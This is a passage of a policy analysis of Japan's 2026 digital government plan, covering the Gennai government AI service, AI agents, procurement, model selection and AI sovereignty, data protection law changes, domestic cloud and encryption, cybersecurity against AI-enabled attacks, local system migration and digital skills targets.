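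Entry 1-15 concerns the people affected by official decisions. The communications ministry runs a study group on AI and the general laws on administration, including the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, which requires an authority to give reasons when it refuses an application, and the Administrative Complaint Review Act, which lets people challenge decisions. If an official refuses a permit largely because an AI tool rated the application poorly, the official may be unable to give a reason that the applicant can contest.

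NTT Data is already developing such a tool, which will help labour officials review companies' applications for certificates recognising their support for women's careers and for parents. But under the plan, the communications ministry need only "continue" studying a guideline and other legal questions, with no deadline.

### Buying software and reducing office work

When a ministry orders a computer system, it has to write a detailed specification of what the system must do. Under entry 1-11, the Digital Agency is to work out how ministries should write these specifications in formats such as Markdown and JSON, which mark headings and data fields in plain text so that software can read them reliably. A supplier's AI tools could then work directly from the specification. The agency will first try AI in its own software development, then revise the government's IT standards.

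Under entry 1-12, the agency is to begin testing contracts in fiscal year 2026 in which the supplier uses AI to develop the system. It expects lower costs, faster delivery and better software. It will also study whether to give credit to bids with original proposals for using AI. Such credit could reward bidders for describing AI tools rather than for offering a cheaper or better system. To learn much from the trial, the agency would need to compare prices, delivery times and defects with those of ordinary contracts, but the entry contains no such measures.

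Entry 1-13 follows the agency's own advice to redesign work before adding AI. Every ministry organises meetings and business trips, but no clear common rules cover this work, so it has largely gone unreformed. The agency is to build a set of systems for such tasks, linked to AI agents and provisionally named the Government AI Workspace. In fiscal year 2026, it will select tasks by how many people they affect, how much work AI could save and how feasible the change is. It will then simplify the procedures and develop a prototype, and services are to follow from fiscal year 2027. These tasks would suit the 20 per cent target well, because they are repetitive and the agency has to estimate their workload anyway.

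### Choosing between models, and Government AI abroad

The general part of the 2026 edition introduces "AI sovereignty" as a basic idea for Government AI. It means that Japan should be able to make its own choices, replace a supplier and withstand being cut off in data, computing power, models and operations. In August, only Amazon and Anthropic supplied Gennai's chat models, so the government was still some way from achieving this.

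As a practical response, entry 4-1 sets out two steps. In fiscal year 2026, the agency is to use several models in Government AI, including domestic ones, and compare their abilities, accuracy, safety and any leaning towards particular values. It will use the comparisons to develop criteria for choosing a model. In fiscal year 2027, it is to start building a platform that selects or combines models according to the task, keeps costs down by taking account of difficulty and urgency, and can switch to another model if a supplier fails or leaves the market. Instructions that work well with one model may give different results with another, so the agency would have to test important applications on the substitute in advance.

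The domestic models come from NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. The agency chose them from 15 applications, partly on the results of a 50-question test that applicants first saw on test day. It planned to try them from about August 2026 to March 2027 and to buy the best for use in fiscal year 2027.

The government wants an impartial comparison of models, but it also wants public purchases to strengthen Japanese AI companies, and these aims may conflict. If the domestic models turn out weaker for most tasks, the agency will have to decide how much performance to give up for autonomy, which entry 4-1 does not settle.

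Entry 4-52 covers offering Government AI abroad, building on Gennai's open-source release. In fiscal year 2026, the agency is to do a first survey of needs in South-East Asia and other developing regions and narrow down the possible partner countries and methods. After further research, it aims to have Government AI in use there from fiscal year 2027. The entry gives no number of countries or users.

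### Outcomes, products and studies

The nine entries contain one measurable outcome. The other commitments are to build or try something, or to finish a study.

| Kind | Entry | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | 1-5 | 20 per cent less staff time on tasks with AI | 2030 |
| To build or try out | 1-5 | Environment and rules for agents built by staff; domestic models in Gennai | FY2026 |
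| | 1-12 | AI-assisted development in the agency's contracts | FY2026 |
| | 1-13 | Prototype of the Government AI Workspace | FY2026 |
| | 4-1 | Start of work on a platform for several models | FY2027 |
| To study | 1-5 | Evaluation of the Gennai trial | FY2026 |
| | 1-6 | Conclusion on revising the guideline for agents | FY2026 |
| | 1-11 | Methods for machine-readable specifications | FY2026 |
| | 1-12 | Procurement rules that encourage suppliers to use AI | FY2026 |
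| | 1-14 | Policy on MCP | FY2026 |
| | 1-15 | Guideline on AI and administrative law | None |
| | 4-1 | Criteria for choosing models | FY2026 |
| | 4-52 | First survey of needs abroad | FY2026 |

The dates are an improvement on the 2025 edition, whose main commitments on AI in government had none. But a ministry can meet a deadline with a prototype that nobody uses. Only the 20 per cent target concerns the effect on officials' work, and the agency cannot check it until it has chosen a baseline.

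## The 2026 edition: data, domestic technology, security and skills

Gennai and the planned agents depend on orderly data, reliable computing services, protection against attacks and skilled staff. The 2026 edition's list of priority policies has entries on all of these. Much of the work began in 2021 or 2022, so several entries already have results to compare with the original promises.

### Public data and legal texts

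In 2021 the government aimed to have the base registries working by 2025. *デジタル行財政改革 取りまとめ２０２６（案）* (2026), the July 2026 draft of the government's programme for digital administrative reform, reports that the Digital Agency had built the company registry by the end of fiscal year 2025, but public bodies had yet to start using it. The property registry is further behind, with maps due by the end of fiscal year 2027 and registration details around the middle of fiscal year 2028. The address registry has current names of towns and districts. The agency will run trials with local governments in fiscal year 2027 before deciding what to do about more exact address data.

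Entry 1-18 aims to make about 50 million procedures more efficient and to have 500 kinds of procedure consult the address registry by 2030. These targets are better than the earlier one because they concern the use of the registries and not just their existence. But the entry does not specify whether the 50 million is a yearly figure or a running total, and it does not define "more efficient". The figure could include both procedures where applicants no longer need to obtain and attach a certificate and procedures where they only have an address filled in automatically.

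The agency already publishes laws, cabinet orders and ministerial ordinances as data. Under entry 1-19, it will add official notices that have legal force, in stages from fiscal year 2026, so that people can search the whole body of rules with generative AI. Legislative drafters are also due to get two functions by March 2027. One checks the wording of amendments for mistakes, and the other uses AI to find how earlier laws phrased a similar point. Both could help prevent errors in bills, and the entry refers to a project team on that problem.

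Under entry 2-18, the agency is to start turning rules into computer code, beginning in fiscal year 2026 with tax and other fields where the rules change often. When the Diet changes a tax rule, an AI agent could then help update the systems that apply it. This should work well for rates and thresholds, but it is harder where a law leaves room for judgement, because whoever writes the code has to choose an interpretation. The entry does not specify what happens if the code and the law differ.

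The 2023 edition had already told the agency to choose and clean administrative data for AI, but three years later the results are limited. About 90 per cent of local governments publish some open data, but the 2026 edition says they have published only part of their data and mentions criticism that the formats have not kept up with generative AI. The agency will spend fiscal year 2026 identifying the problems and revising the terms of use and standard datasets.

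In entry 4-15, the economy ministry argues that developers are running out of internet text to train models on, and that data inside companies will matter more. Japan has a lot of such data in manufacturing. The ministry wants to establish a standard method for making it usable by AI, but the entry gives no date for this. Companies also may not want to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors.

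### What the new data laws change for AI developers

The 2025 edition, adopted on 13 June 2025, included work on a legal framework for data use. The cabinet adopted a separate basic policy on the subject the same day, with medicine, finance, education, transport and industry as the first fields. Two laws followed in 2026.

The first creates a certification scheme for businesses that want to use data held by the state. Entry 4-44 limits eligibility to projects that improve how private businesses handle work connected with official procedures and that benefit the public as a result. A company that uses AI to prepare or check applications might qualify, but one that only wants government records to train a general-purpose model probably would not. The scheme must start within 18 months of the law's promulgation. Before then, the government has to write guidelines on priority fields, data security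 and how certified businesses must manage the data. Until those guidelines exist, developers cannot tell which datasets they could get or on what conditions.

The amendment to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, which the Diet passed in July 2026, affects more developers. According to the reform draft, the bill removes the need for consent when a business handles personal data for statistical purposes, which include AI development. Companies have generally needed consent to pass customers' personal data to another company, which makes it hard to assemble training data from several sources. The stated aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

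The exemption depends on the purpose. A developer can look for general patterns in thousands of patients' records, but under the draft's wording it would not be exempt if it used the same records to make decisions about those patients. Training a model is a difficult case, because models sometimes memorise and repeat details about individuals. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, still has to write the detailed rules, and a lot will depend on what it requires developers to do about memorisation.

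The amendment gives developers easier access to data. In return, it strengthens protections for facial data and children's data and introduces administrative fines for misuse. The commission needs more staff to enforce these rules, and the draft includes a commitment to strengthen the commission but no staffing figure.

A government panel is considering whether to let researchers use health records unless the patient objects, and how to treat genome data and medical scans, which are hard to anonymise. If its conclusions require legislation, the government aims to submit a bill to the Diet in 2027.

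### Cloud services, models and data centres in Japan

The entries on domestic technology give several reasons for wanting more autonomy. In entry 4-16, the communications ministry links Japan's dependence on foreign companies for generative AI to the country's digital trade deficit, to economic security and to models that handle Japanese culture and customs poorly. The economy ministry worries that the government would have trouble quickly replacing a foreign cloud supplier that failed or withdrew.

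In earlier editions, the main aim for Government Cloud was to move systems onto it. Under entry 4-2, the agency is also to speed up the use of Japanese cloud services for some systems, such as those that must keep working in a disaster. This includes other cloud services whose operators can run and repair them entirely within Japan. Government orders would give Japanese providers early business and help them improve. The agency will offer a development environment for these clouds in fiscal year 2026, but there is no target for their share of government systems.

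Entry 4-3 concerns encryption keys, the secret codes that lock and unlock stored data. By March 2027, ministries that use a foreign provider on Government Cloud should be able to generate their keys in a Japanese provider's cloud. This gives Japan control over how the keys are made, but the protection is limited. In the usual form of this arrangement, the customer then imports the key into the foreign provider's system, which uses it to unlock the data there. To keep the provider from ever reading the data, a ministry would have to hold the key outside that system, which the entry does not require.

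The way a supplier builds a system can also create dependence. Software that relies on functions only one cloud company offers has to be rewritten before it can move to another. Under entry 4-4, the agency is to publish guidelines in fiscal year 2026 on avoiding such functions, moving between clouds and setting suitable contract lengths. These guidelines may strengthen the government's bargaining position more than buying Japanese technology would, since ministries can negotiate better when they are able to switch suppliers. The agency also plans its first office for open-source software, partly for the same reason.

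NICT, a public research institute for communications technology, is developing the evaluation system in entry 4-16. The system will test generative AI output for reliability and bias, taking Japanese culture and customs into account, and is also meant to cover agents and several AI systems working together. The plan aims to "widen" its use in the public sector by 2030 but gives no target number of ministries or systems. The generative AI guideline already warned officials about models that reflect Japan poorly, but gave them no common test.

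Entry 4-11 sets a target of having 20 per cent of data centre capacity, measured by server floor area, outside the Tokyo and Osaka areas by the end of fiscal year 2030. Earlier editions also aimed to spread data centres, but the 2026 edition plans electricity and communications networks together, so that operators can build where power is available. The state supports trials and private projects, but companies decide where to build, and many will prefer to stay near their customers. The government could use its own demand to influence them, but so far entry 4-12 only commits it to study where public bodies' data should be, with no deadline.

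None of these entries includes an estimate of what greater autonomy will cost. The edition also gives some reason to doubt the quality of domestic technology. In entry 4-14, the economy ministry's first goal for a domestic model that handles several kinds of data is to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. Success would give Japan a domestic equivalent of models that companies can already get. That may be worth paying for as insurance, but ministries would need to know how much they are paying and for which systems the insurance matters.

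### Preparing for attacks that use AI

The security passages of the 2022 edition mentioned AI only as part of a future society that would depend on networks. The 2026 edition treats it as a tool for attackers. Entry 1-2 cites "the recent case of Claude Mythos" as a reason to prepare for attacks that use rapidly improving AI and AI agents. Mythos is a model from the American company Anthropic, which restricts access to it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it, according to the company's November 2026 announcement of the current version.

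The entry covers the Government Solution Service, the standard computers and networks that the Digital Agency provides to ministries. The agency is to work out new defences and install them within fiscal year 2026, which is fast for a government system. Seven more bodies, including the tax agency and the economy ministry, are due to join the service that year, and the agency wants at least 270,000 users by the end of fiscal year 2030. A shared service lets a small team of specialists protect all users at once, but a single serious flaw could affect most of the central government.

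Entry 5-1 covers the government-wide response, a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield. The Cabinet Secretariat leads it, with 11 other ministries and agencies. One part deals with operators of critical infrastructure, and the other with finding and repairing software flaws. The repairs matter most, because finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed. The ministries are to act quickly, check progress and add measures if necessary, but the entry contains no deadlines or indicators that would let outsiders judge whether they do.

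Other entries are more specific about defence. The Digital Agency will use advanced AI to deal with flaws in government systems, and AI will also help monitor those systems for early signs of trouble. The communications ministry published a guideline on protecting AI systems from attack in fiscal year 2025, and now wants other government guidelines to reflect it. That would be useful for Gennai's agents, which will be able to do more damage than a chatbot.

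Local governments and hospitals are more vulnerable because they hold sensitive data and have few specialists. From fiscal year 2027, the communications ministry plans to offer every local government a system that finds weaknesses visible from outside, and to send in experts after serious incidents. The health ministry aims for all major regional hospitals to have security measures in place by 2030. It found that many hospitals struggled to manage their many outside connections, and it will help about 300 reorganise their networks in fiscal year 2026.

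### Local systems: a missed deadline and higher costs

Local governments were supposed to move their core systems, such as those for resident records and taxes, to standard versions by March 2026. They had moved 24,353 by then, or about 70 per cent. In January 2025 the agency had expected 2,989 of 34,592 systems to miss the deadline. If the total was still 34,592, more than 10,000 missed it, over three times the forecast.

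The government now allows the late systems about five years from the original deadline, and aims to have dealt with most of them by March 2027. The delay also affects AI. Standard systems hold data in the same format, so a supplier can build one AI tool for many towns. While some towns still have old systems, the supplier has to build extra connections for those towns or leave them out.

The move has also not produced the 30 per cent cut in running costs that the government targeted. Entry 2-2 deals with a rise in costs in fiscal year 2026, which it calls temporary, and promises action on permanent increases from fiscal year 2027. The state has created a subsidy for local governments that draw up plans to reduce their costs, and it offers to check suppliers' estimates. According to the reform draft, 333 local governments had asked for these checks by 26 June 2026, and the checks were complete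 for 177.

The agency will start to assess the 30 per cent target in fiscal year 2026, adjusting for exchange rates and prices. This is reasonable because outside factors did change, but the agency should also publish the unadjusted figures, since local governments pay the actual bills. This experience is the best available evidence on the cost of large moves to shared platforms, and it is a reason for caution about the savings the plan expects from AI.

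### The 2.3 million digital workers

The government did much better on its skills target. It aimed to train 2.3 million digital workers from fiscal year 2022 through 2026, and reached that total a year early. The 2026 edition still lists March 2027 as the deadline.

The figure counts people who have gone through training, so it measures what ministries and educational institutions have provided. It does not measure how many of them now do digital work, how good they are at it or whether they earn more. A student who takes a data course and then becomes a shop manager can count as much as a programmer who retrains in security. The government could meet the target while employers still complained of a shortage.

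A successor target based on jobs and pay would better reflect the government's aim of moving workers into growing industries. It would also be harder to meet, because ministries control the number of training places but not whom companies hire. Pay can also rise for reasons other than training, so the government would need to compare trainees with similar people who had no training. Under entry 6-1, ministries and an expert panel are to settle the next target by about March 2027. They will also consider how to track changes in the skills employers need.

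According to entry 6-2, generative AI and agents are blurring the definitions of digital jobs. From fiscal year 2027, the Digital Agency is to add new AI skills to a national platform where people record their qualifications. The economy ministry is changing its IT examinations and adding one on data management.

In the entry on training the government's own digital staff, the long-term goal adds nothing to the short-term one. Both are for 80 per cent of participants to say that they have used what they learned.

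### A new council and a larger Digital Agency

Two weeks before the cabinet adopted the 2026 edition, the government decided to reorganise the council behind its digital administrative reforms, the デジタル行財政改革会議. The council's programme summary, *デジタル行財政改革取りまとめ2026 概要* (2026), announced that the council would become the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council. The new council was to work with the AI strategy headquarters and the council on regulatory reform, and to thoroughly review the laws and guidelines that affect AI. The government set it up in October 2026, and its interim report is due by the end of the year.

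The old council's secretariat was to move from the Cabinet Secretariat to the Digital Agency in September. This lets the agency help prepare reforms in fields such as medicine, transport and education, though it still cannot order another ministry to change a law.

The agency is also adding staff. The 2024 edition set a target of about 1,500 employees without a firm date. Entry 8-1 now sets the deadline at the end of fiscal year 2027, with 100 additional staff by March 2027.

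The agency's control over budgets is also changing. Until now, the main test for government systems has been whether ministries cut running costs. Starting with requests for fiscal year 2027, the agency will also weigh a system's benefits, and will in principle refuse a request if the ministry cannot justify the cost. An AI project that costs more to run but saves a lot of staff time would have a better chance under this test. But the ministry would need a credible estimate of the time saved, and the government has not yet settled how to measure that even for Gennai.
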